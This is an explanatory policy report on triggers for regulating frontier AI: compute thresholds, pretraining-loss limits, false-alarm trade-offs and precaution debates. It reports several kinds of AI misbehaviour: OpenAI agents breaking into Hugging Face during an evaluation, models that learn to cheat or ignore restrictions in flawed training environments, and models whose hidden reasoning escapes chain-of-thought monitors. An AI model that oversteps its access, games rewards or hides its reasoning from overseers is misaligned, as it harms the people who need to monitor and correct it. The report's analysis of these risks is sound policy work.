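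The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The law may also apply to models that a company never releases, as Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. That would help with models that speed up AI research inside the company, because tests timed to a release can miss them.

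### America: a higher line and less notice

California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in amended form in March 2026, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds.

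Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. All three states' laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law doesn't require companies to announce training runs in advance.

California's AI safety law uses a compute threshold to determine which developers it covers and a separate test to determine which incidents they must report. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the break-in did not meet the law's test for reporting.

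An earlier federal scheme, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, would have given more notice. It required developers to report ongoing and planned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, along with their security measures and safety-test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The order also covered computing clusters with a top speed of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100 chips. A cluster can be reported even earlier than a training run, though the report shows only what the owner could train.

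In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to put this into practice. Every quarter, companies would have reported any qualifying run planned for the next six months, then had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. A run planned well ahead would have appeared in a report roughly three to six months before it started. With the six months from the earlier example, the total warning would have been nine to twelve months. The rule would not have delayed any run. It never took effect because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

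### A fixed line catches less each year

A fixed threshold decays because better algorithms get more capability out of each operation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take

10²⁶ / 6ᵗ

after t years. That is 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and less than 10²⁵ after about 15 months. If the gain is only threefold a year, the tenfold drop takes 25 months.

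This decay also uses up the safety buffer. With sixfold annual gains, a threshold set at 1/27 of the hazard level loses its buffer in 22 months. After that, a company could train a dangerous model without crossing the threshold.

In December 2026, Anthropic published evidence that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations is already too high to cover every leading model. Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Some of them had advanced the frontier. If Kaplan's count includes everything that California's does, those models aren't "frontier models" under the state's law. Anthropic could still be a frontier developer, since one model above the threshold is enough to qualify.

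Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. That weakens Heim and Koessler's argument that outsiders can verify training compute, because they can check a company's count only if they can see its records. A regulator who relied on public estimates might have thought that these models were above the threshold.

Training has also changed since lawmakers chose these numbers. When they drafted the EU's law, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on reasoning training, artificial training data and *distillation*, in which a large model teaches a smaller one. Under the Commission's guidelines, the small model's developer counts the compute used to generate private training data with the large model, but not the compute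 used to train the large model. A small model could so gain much of the ability of a 10²⁷ FLOP model and still be under 10²⁵ FLOP.

### The dispute over 10²⁵ in Congress

In October 2026, a draft federal bill written by Anthropic began circulating in Congress. It classed models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He said some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

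Sacks addressed the subject again on 30 November. EconoTimes reports in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* that he said the proposed threshold was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models. He argued that large companies could afford compliance more easily than small ones, so the law might protect the companies it was meant to restrain.

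The threshold of 10²⁵ operations will probably catch more and more companies. By the Commission's figures, that much computation takes 5.6 million chip-hours on H100s. At $2 an hour, it costs about $11 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and the price will fall as chips improve. According to Rijo, Epoch AI had counted 33 public models at or above the threshold, from 12 developers, by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

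But Kaplan's figures, published four days after Sacks's remarks, weaken the claim that 10²⁵ operations is far below the frontier. Some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, which is less than ten times the proposed threshold. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would exclude them. Smaller developers also catch up without using more compute. If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, a company that keeps training at 10²⁵ could match today's 10²⁷ models in about two years and seven months. It might take longer because the leading companies keep many of their methods secret.

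The burden on a start-up that crosses the compute line depends on what it must do next. If it only has to send the government an estimate, a false alarm takes a few hours of work. A full programme of testing and security could cost a small company a large part of its budget, and Sacks's objection would then be serious. The draft's power to block models was narrower than its compute line, applying only to models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

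Safety advocates also criticized the bill, saying it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the bill.

### Which way should the line move?

A threshold can be indexed so that it changes every year by a formula, but people who call a threshold outdated can want opposite changes. Some want it to keep covering models as capable as those it first covered, which means lowering it as algorithms improve. Others want it to cover only the leading models, which means raising it as the largest training runs grow. The table starts both versions at 10²⁶ and assumes that algorithms improve sixfold a year while the largest runs grow 4.5-fold.

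| Years later | Line for the same capability | Line for the leading models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 9.1 × 10²⁷ |

After three years the two lines are about 20,000 times apart. The falling line is the right threshold for a danger that begins at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon. But by the third year it would cover training runs that cost about half a million dollars, so a regulator would have to deal with a very large number of developers. The rising line keeps the number of developers manageable. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold covering every run within a factor of ten of the largest so far would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year. A rising line suits dangers that nobody has identified yet, which are most likely to appear first in the most capable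 models, but it ends oversight of older levels of capability even if they are still dangerous.

European law leans towards a threshold that rises over time, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new act of parliament. It listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April it still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one, Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Epoch AI concludes that under any such rule, regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

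A company-size test, like the $500 million revenue test in California and New York, would answer much of Sacks's objection. But a new laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a leading model before it has any customers, and a revenue test would miss it. A test based on spending would cover that laboratory and still exempt most start-ups. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California still faces in implementing its law.

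Capability tests can catch the small or distilled models that a compute threshold misses, but they need a model to test, so they can't replace notice before training. In a combined system based on Heim and Koessler's first filter, a low compute threshold could require only notice, so false alarms would impose little burden, and later test results could trigger the heavier duties. The threshold would still have to fall over time, or the tests would also have to cover models below it.

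The EU and California count reinforcement learning toward their compute thresholds, so developers can't stay under them by moving compute out of pretraining. The combined count works less well as an early warning. Suppose a company plans a run of 8 × 10²⁴ operations, below the EU's threshold, and decides after pretraining to add 3 × 10²⁴ of reinforcement learning. The total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁵, above the threshold, but the regulator learns this only when the model is nearly finished. The count also gives every operation equal weight, though further training that takes little compute can add a lot of capability.

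## Limits based on pretraining loss

OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed limits based on pretraining loss. Unlike a compute threshold, such a limit doesn't weaken as algorithms improve, because loss measures the result of training rather than the computation used. Developers also know the loss at the end of pretraining, before they have taught the model to hold a conversation or carry out tasks. However, some of the largest gains in capability have come with almost no change in loss.

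### Seeing the limit in advance

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. Pretraining loss is the average of this loss over text the model hasn't seen. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50 percent would have a loss of 0.69. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss, or 2 in this example, so "log-perplexity" is another name for loss.

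Loss usually falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, so developers can forecast a large run's loss from smaller runs. Suppose runs of 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations reach losses of 0.90, 0.82 and 0.756, and no model could get below 0.5. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.5. A run of 10²⁵ operations should reach about 0.705, and a run 30 percent larger should reach 0.70. A company bound by a limit of 0.70 could predict before starting either run that only the larger one should reach the limit.

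The company can also measure the loss at any point during the run, and the test needs no specialists, so it can check as often as every few days. Outsiders may wait much longer to learn the loss. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, points out that Anthropic's published loss curve ends with three internal models from August, September and November 2026. Anthropic had released none of them by early December. A regulator who received each loss when the company measured it would have known about the August model at least three months before the public could use it.

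### Pachocki's proposal

OpenAI measures loss on its own private code, which it knows isn't on the internet, according to an OpenAI speaker quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5*. If the test text were online, a model could have memorised it and would then look better than it is.

Pachocki argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use loss to compare models and to set shared safety standards. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Extrapolating from recent progress, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

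He also expects some safety checks to become less effective as loss falls. Companies currently rely heavily on reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers advised by Pachocki and others found that models with lower loss can reason better without writing anything down. A monitor that reads the chain of thought would then see less of the model's reasoning. If that is right, a fall in loss brings new dangers closer and also weakens one of the protections against them.

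Pachocki therefore proposes "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first in a series of limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

He leaves the value of the limit open. He expects new abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, and a limit would presumably have to stop companies before they got there. How far above that range it must be depends on how fast loss is falling. Because loss falls, the buffer formula becomes T = H + gL. If the hazard level is 0.70 and the response takes 18 months, the trigger should be 0.93 at the recent pace that Cotra and Denain found for OpenAI (0.156 a year), but 0.73 at the earlier pace (0.022). GPT-4o, from 2024, was already below 0.93. A limit that companies obey can be closer to the hazard level, since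 stopping gives them more time, but somebody still has to choose the number. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Pachocki also doesn't say who would judge whether a company had reached the limit, or how anyone would verify the milestone. A new monitoring method might work well on the models its developers tested and fail on the next one. In a comment on Davidmanheim's (2026) forum post, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Without such evidence, companies would either stay at the limit indefinitely or cross it based on a disputed judgement. According to Davidmanheim, three people defending the idea soon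 replied that OpenAI wasn't making a specific proposal yet.

### A weaker model stopped first

Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. He compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures:

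| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same pretraining loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher on the AECI. At the earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, that gain would take almost 14 months. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The gap was smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

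Pretraining loss can miss capability gains for years. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A trigger set just below GPT-4's loss might not have fired at any point during the rise of reasoning models.

Kaplan's examples come mostly from 2024 and early 2025, when pretraining was contributing unusually little at OpenAI. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, saw growing evidence at the time that pretraining might be "hitting a wall" and warned that laws relied too heavily on it. OpenAI's pretraining loss has since begun to fall again, starting with GPT-5.3, so regulators may learn more from it about the next few models than they could have about o1 and o3. But companies could shift away from pretraining again just as quickly, especially if doing so let them avoid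 a limit on it.

### Gaming the number

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could make their models' loss look worse without making the models weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). A model that gave the letter Z a probability of zero could still be extremely capable, but its loss on any text containing Z would be infinite.

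An auditor would notice that immediately, but a subtler version might go unnoticed. Suppose a model assigns the correct token a probability 150 times too low at one in every hundred positions. Its average loss rises by 0.05, so a true loss of 0.69 becomes 0.74, above a permitted minimum of 0.70. A little further training could then correct the error.

Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and retrain the model briefly to bring out any hidden ability. Even then, auditors may find it hard to say what counts as gaming, because a company might have good reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to use data that happen to make its loss worse. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most other measures, provided nobody deliberately sabotages it on the test text. Kaplan suggests that regulatory scrutiny might deter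 gaming.

His third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would lead honest companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks in *environments* that reward good results. If an environment rewards the wrong thing, the model can learn to cheat or to ignore restrictions. Anthropic has thousands of these environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and circumstantial, so it doesn't establish that a loss limit would do more harm than good. But a government imposing one would have to watch how companies used the computing power they could no longer use for pretraining.

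The shift could also defeat the limit's purpose. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That researcher could then help build smarter systems while its developer stayed within the limit.

### Progress that builds up behind a limit

A loss limit stops companies from training better base models, but their researchers can still work out how to by testing new methods in small runs. This unused progress, often called an *overhang*, builds up until somebody lifts or breaks the limit.

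Suppose companies hold at the limit for a year while algorithms improve sixfold. The first large run after that has six times the effective compute that the same chips would have provided a year earlier. If effective compute normally grows 27x a year, that is six and a half months of growth arriving at once, or about 7.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If companies also keep buying chips at the usual rate, a full year's growth of 14 points could arrive in one step. A planner relying on the limit would need a safety buffer that allows for this jump. A similar jump may already have happened without any limit, if gw is right that OpenAI's recent acceleration came from a backlog of research.

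A thief could also use the overhang. Stein-Perlman argues that if China stole the accumulated methods, the companies would probably suddenly abandon the limit. Lorica reports that Anthropic also warned that companies could use the delay to find better ways to train models.

Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a loss limit, even a simple rule against training any model to a lower loss for the next few months. They argue that the delay is useful in itself, and that an overhang makes it harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. Companies might also lift the limit gradually, or never. Pachocki's version would create less of an overhang than a cap on all capabilities, because companies could keep improving models in the later stages of training. Larsen and colleagues would support it more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining algorithms.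 That restriction would be much harder to enforce, because small experiments are easier to hide than a training run on tens of thousands of chips.

### One scale for several companies

OpenAI and Anthropic can't simply apply the same limit, because they divide text into tokens differently. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token.

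Suppose two equally good models read the same file of 5,000 characters, and each has a total loss of 1,050. The first splits the file into 1,500 tokens and the second into 1,750. Their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.60, so the second seems far beyond Pachocki's range and the first only at its edge. Dividing by characters instead gives 0.21 for both.

Even figures from a single company may need this correction. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports concern that the published curve may not account for the change. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that it used a small amount of test text.

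Counting characters doesn't correct for differences between the companies' test texts. Repetitive code is easier to predict than unusual code, so equally good models would get different scores. Comparing slopes also needs care. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss has fallen faster in 2026 too, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was relatively flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

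Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared test dataset. It would have to stay secret, because a company that trained on it would get a misleadingly low loss, making comparisons with its rivals unfair. An evaluator could run the test inside each company without showing developers the dataset or removing the model weights. The evaluator would also have to replace the text from time to time and test a few models on both versions to convert the limit to the new scale.

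A simpler agreement could prohibit each company from lowering its loss more than, say, 0.05 below its own best as of a certain date. That wouldn't require a common scale, but it would preserve the leader's advantage, so trailing companies might refuse to sign.

### What a loss trigger needs beside it

Loss is most useful for catching a sudden improvement in pretraining, such as OpenAI's in 2026. A rule could require developers to notify a regulator, strengthen security and book outside testers before any run forecast to fall below a set loss. A false alarm would then do little harm. Stopping a run because of a false alarm would do much more, and loss alone is weak grounds for stopping one while nobody knows which abilities a model will have at a given loss.

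Kaplan would also track the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. For example, a rule that triggered at a loss of 0.89 or an AECI score of 145 would have covered both GPT-4.5 and o3. But the score would have come only after o3's reinforcement learning, so the rule would have given less notice of o3, the more capable model.

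A regulator could get that notice earlier by asking how much reinforcement learning a company is planning. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies allocate their compute, how much AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. If the figures were detailed enough, they could show a company moving its chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning after reaching the limit, or using them for research that it planned to apply once the limit was lifted. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures, so a regulator would not have to rely only on what the company reports.

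## Weighing false alarms against missed hazards

An early trigger gives more time to respond but causes more false alarms. How many are worth accepting depends on how much harm each one does, how much harm a missed hazard would do, and how likely the hazard is.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a government can put protections in place for $1 billion. If a dangerous model arrives without them, it does $21 billion of damage, and with them it does none. Acting costs $1 billion whatever happens, while doing nothing costs, on average, $21 billion times the probability of the hazard. The government should therefore act when

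p > C / L

where p is the probability of harm, C the cost of acting and L the loss avoided. Here the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. A government that follows this rule will often act for nothing. If it responds to 100 separate warnings, each with a 5 percent chance of being real, about 95 will be false alarms. But the 100 responses cost $100 billion and avert about $105 billion of damage.

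L includes only the loss that the response averts. If the protections would stop only half the damage, the threshold doubles to 9.5 percent. So a response that comes too late to do much good needs stronger evidence to justify it.

### Where to put the threshold

The cost-loss rule requires a probability, but a test produces a score. *Signal detection theory* connects the two. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* illustrates it with a commuter who looks out of the window each morning to decide whether to cycle or drive. Any rule based on the sky will sometimes lead to a needless drive on a dry day that started out grey (a false alarm) or a soaking on a wet day that started out bright (a miss).

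Suppose the test scores of harmless models follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those of models that will become dangerous follow a second bell curve centred on d. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so d measures how clearly the test separates the two groups. If the trigger fires above a score of x, the average cost of errors is lowest when

x = d/2 + ln(b)/d

where b is the odds against the hazard, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm and divided by the cost of a miss. To derive this, divide the height of the dangerous curve at x by the height of the harmless one, which gives e^(dx − d²/2). Responding is worthwhile where this ratio exceeds b, and solving for x gives the formula. If b is 1, the threshold lies midway between the curves. Likelier hazards and costlier misses lower it. *Combining the unequal variance signal detection model with the health belief model*, a paper on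 medical decisions for tinnitus patients, calls a threshold "lenient" when the ratio is below 1.

Suppose the hazard has a 10 percent chance of arriving, so the odds against it are 9 to 1. A false alarm costs $1 billion. A miss causes $21 billion of damage but saves the $1 billion cost of acting, so it costs $20 billion more than a timely response. That makes b equal to 9 × 1/20, or 0.45. The government can use a late, clear signal, such as a test of the dangerous ability itself, or an early, weak one, such as a precursor.

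| | Late, clear signal (d = 2) | Early, weak signal (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| Hazards caught | 92% | 90% |
| Safe cases with a false alarm | 27% | 62% |
| Alarms that are real | 27% | 14% |
| Average cost of errors | $0.41 billion | $0.75 billion |

The early trigger catches almost as many hazards, but it also fires for most harmless models, so only one in seven of its alarms (14 percent) is real. Acting on them is still worthwhile, because that rate is about three times the 4.8 percent threshold. Using even this weak signal is better than always responding regardless of the evidence, which would cost an average of $0.9 billion in false alarms. The calculation leaves out the possibility that people will ignore later alarms after seeing six in seven turn out to be false.

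The table also assumes that both responses work equally well, but the reason for wanting an early signal is that a late response may avert only part of the harm. The early signal's errors cost $0.34 billion more on average. The late signal catches a hazard in 9.2 percent of all cases, and at $20 billion each, those catches are worth $1.84 billion on average if the response averts all the harm. With both thresholds held fixed, the early signal is therefore cheaper only if the late response would avert less than about 81 percent of the harm.

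If harm would build up evenly over five years, a response that came 11 months late would lose about 18 percent of its value, and the two signals would cost about the same. A response nine months late, as in the earlier bad case, would lose 15 percent, so the late signal would still be slightly cheaper. If the same harm built up over two years, a nine-month delay would lose 38 percent, and the late signal would cost $1.10 billion, compared with $0.75 billion for the early signal.

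These results depend heavily on the assumed 10 percent chance that the hazard arrives. If the chance were 1 percent, the formula would raise both thresholds, and the late signal would catch 58 percent of hazards and the early one only 14 percent. People who agree on how bad false alarms and missed hazards are, and on the quality of the tests, can therefore still disagree about whether an early trigger is useful because they disagree about how likely the hazard is.

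### Irreversible harm

One argument for acting early depends on two premises, that some harms are permanent and that people gradually learn whether a technology is dangerous. If both are true, adopting the technology slowly at first preserves the option of stopping, which fast adoption may destroy. Society should therefore adopt it more slowly than its average costs and benefits alone would suggest.

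Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, use an economic model to study this tradeoff. Each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, and if it does, some industries that adopted it can't switch back. Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. In the model, the best path is to adopt slowly and speed up only when society is fairly sure the technology is safe.

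Faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. In the model, damage grows with the technology's capability, so a disaster does more harm if progress is fast. A short delay also matters less, because most of the benefits lie further in the future.

The economist Joshua Gans objects in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that this result depends on how people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that knowledge comes with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans points out that if harms show up only in use, people learn nothing about them by waiting.

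Suppose a technology brings benefits of 1 in each of two periods, but does damage of 4 per period if it is dangerous. The chance of danger is 35 percent, and benefits and damage in the second period count for 10 percent less. Using the technology in the first period loses 0.4 on average (0.35 × 4 − 1), but society then learns whether it is dangerous. In the 65 percent of cases where it is safe, society can keep it and gain another 0.9, which adds 0.585 on average. Adopting at once is therefore better than never adopting, provided society can withdraw the technology if it proves dangerous. If it can't, adopting at once loses 0.76 on average.

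The argument for an early trigger is much stronger when a mistake can't be undone. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall published weights. Learning through use also works badly when the first failure could be catastrophic. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. With 95 percent confidence, nine successes in a row rule out only a failure rate above 28 percent.

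Policies can be hard to reverse too. Pommeret and Prieur, in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, note that permanent environmental damage favours earlier and stricter rules, while the sunk cost of the rules favours later and weaker ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. An early trigger is easier to defend if the measures it sets off expire unless renewed.

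### The value of waiting

The opposite argument is that a government should wait if acting is expensive, better information is coming, and acting later is still possible. Suppose again that the hazard has a 10 percent chance of arriving. Protections cost $1 billion now or, because the work would be rushed, $2 billion next year. By then, research will have shown for certain whether the hazard is real. Waiting costs $0.2 billion on average, because the government would pay the $2 billion in one case in ten. So it should wait, even though acting now would be better than never acting.

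That conclusion fails if the later response comes too late. If that response would avert only half of the $21 billion in damage, waiting costs $1.25 billion on average, and the government should act now. In this example, waiting is better only if the later response would still avert at least 62 percent of the damage. A less conclusive research result would make waiting less attractive.

The evidence may also fail to arrive. Casper and colleagues argue that AI companies disclose selectively, that researchers neglect harms that are hard to measure, and that much of the research comes from the industry that new rules would affect. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more evidence.

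Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from *process* rules, such as requirements to register models, assess risks and report incidents. Thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing evidence. The cost-loss rule supports this distinction, since a reporting duty that costs $10 million and would help to avert $1 billion of damage is worth having if the chance of needing it is above 1 percent.

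### When the assumed loss is enormous

The cost-loss rule can also lead to an extreme conclusion:

1. An AI catastrophe could do more damage than any protective measure would cost, by a factor of thousands or millions.
2. Nobody can show that its probability is zero.
3. A government should act whenever the probability exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss avoided.
4. So almost any warning justifies almost any response.

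If a miss is 20,000 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 20 times, the threshold probability falls to 0.005 percent. With a 10 percent chance of the hazard, even the clear, late signal would then raise a false alarm in 99.8 percent of safe cases, so the test barely affects the decision. If these numbers are right, permanent protection is a better choice than a trigger.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, reject the calculation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past ones, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules, but neither method works for AI catastrophe. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor add that calculations with infinite losses tend to give absurd results.

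They also point out that a response can increase the danger it is meant to reduce. For example, restricting powerful AI to a few companies might keep it from terrorists, but it would also concentrate power and create single points of failure. If a restriction lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points in one way and raises it by 0.1 in another, it averts no loss on average, however large the assumed loss. This is a good reply to step 4, because the rule requires an estimate of the loss that a particular response would avert, and the size of the total loss doesn't provide one.

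The reply doesn't justify ignoring unlikely disasters. Sarma and colleagues observe that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends specifying the extreme outcome first, then using scenarios to plan for it. Such plans cost little, so a large possible loss easily justifies them, but a costly restriction needs evidence that it would reduce the risk.

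### Demonstrated or anticipated danger

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it, than restrict AI on the basis of predictions. They call a risk "speculative" if more research could show that it was zero all along. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider catastrophic misalignment (an AI pursuing harmful goals that its makers never intended) speculative.

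Their later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, allows for precaution but sets a higher standard of justification for measures that respond to anticipated harm, restrict people who aren't directly responsible for it, or bypass normal lawmaking. It also argues that restrictions would probably achieve little. Freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, so keeping a capability from the public delays access by a few months at most. Governments could use their effort better by helping hospitals and power companies find their own security flaws, or by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

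The essay's main precedent is computer security. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person can have been freely available for years, and defenders have made good use of them. The American government once restricted the export of encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that such transitions were painful and that government action might have reduced the damage from early internet attacks.

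Those who favour earlier action emphasise that evidence accumulates slowly and institutions respond slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes no policy recommendations, but it describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting on limited evidence may produce ineffective or harmful policies, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but argues that waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable when the harm would be severe. It still defers addressing some risks until there is more evidence about the relevant capabilities, because it assumes that safety research will speed up enough for researchers to foresee them in time.

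Both camps see value in early-warning systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that such systems may ease the dilemma, and Narayanan and Kapoor count them among the "no regret" policies that would help however AI develops, along with incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The camps disagree mainly about what a warning should trigger.

Resilience doesn't remove the need for early action, because securing a country's hospitals against AI-assisted attacks also takes time. The few months gained from a restriction are also more useful if defenders are already using them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this point, since they regard tests before release as a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare.

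The evidence that should trigger a policy also depends on the type of harm. Sarma and colleagues suggest basing safety and security measures on what AI can do, and workforce policies on observed effects such as lost jobs. A government can compensate people after they lose their jobs, but it can't reverse an epidemic.

### Choosing without probabilities

If planners can't agree on probabilities, they can compare how badly each trigger might turn out. *Regret* is how much worse a choice turns out in a given scenario than the best choice would have. *Minimax regret* means picking the option whose largest regret is smallest.

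In the earlier example, the hazard level is 190 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the response takes 18 months. The table shows the regret of three triggers, in billions of dollars, if each month of protection before it is needed costs $0.1 billion and each month of exposure costs $1 billion.

| Scenario | Trigger at 169 | Trigger at 159 | Trigger at 154 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points a year | 1.4 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
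| 14 points a year | 0 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 20 points a year, 6-point jump | 9.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 9.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

A planner who trusted the recent trend would choose 169, and one who prepared only for the fastest scenario would choose 154. Minimax regret gives 159, which isn't the best choice in any scenario but is never far worse than the best choice.

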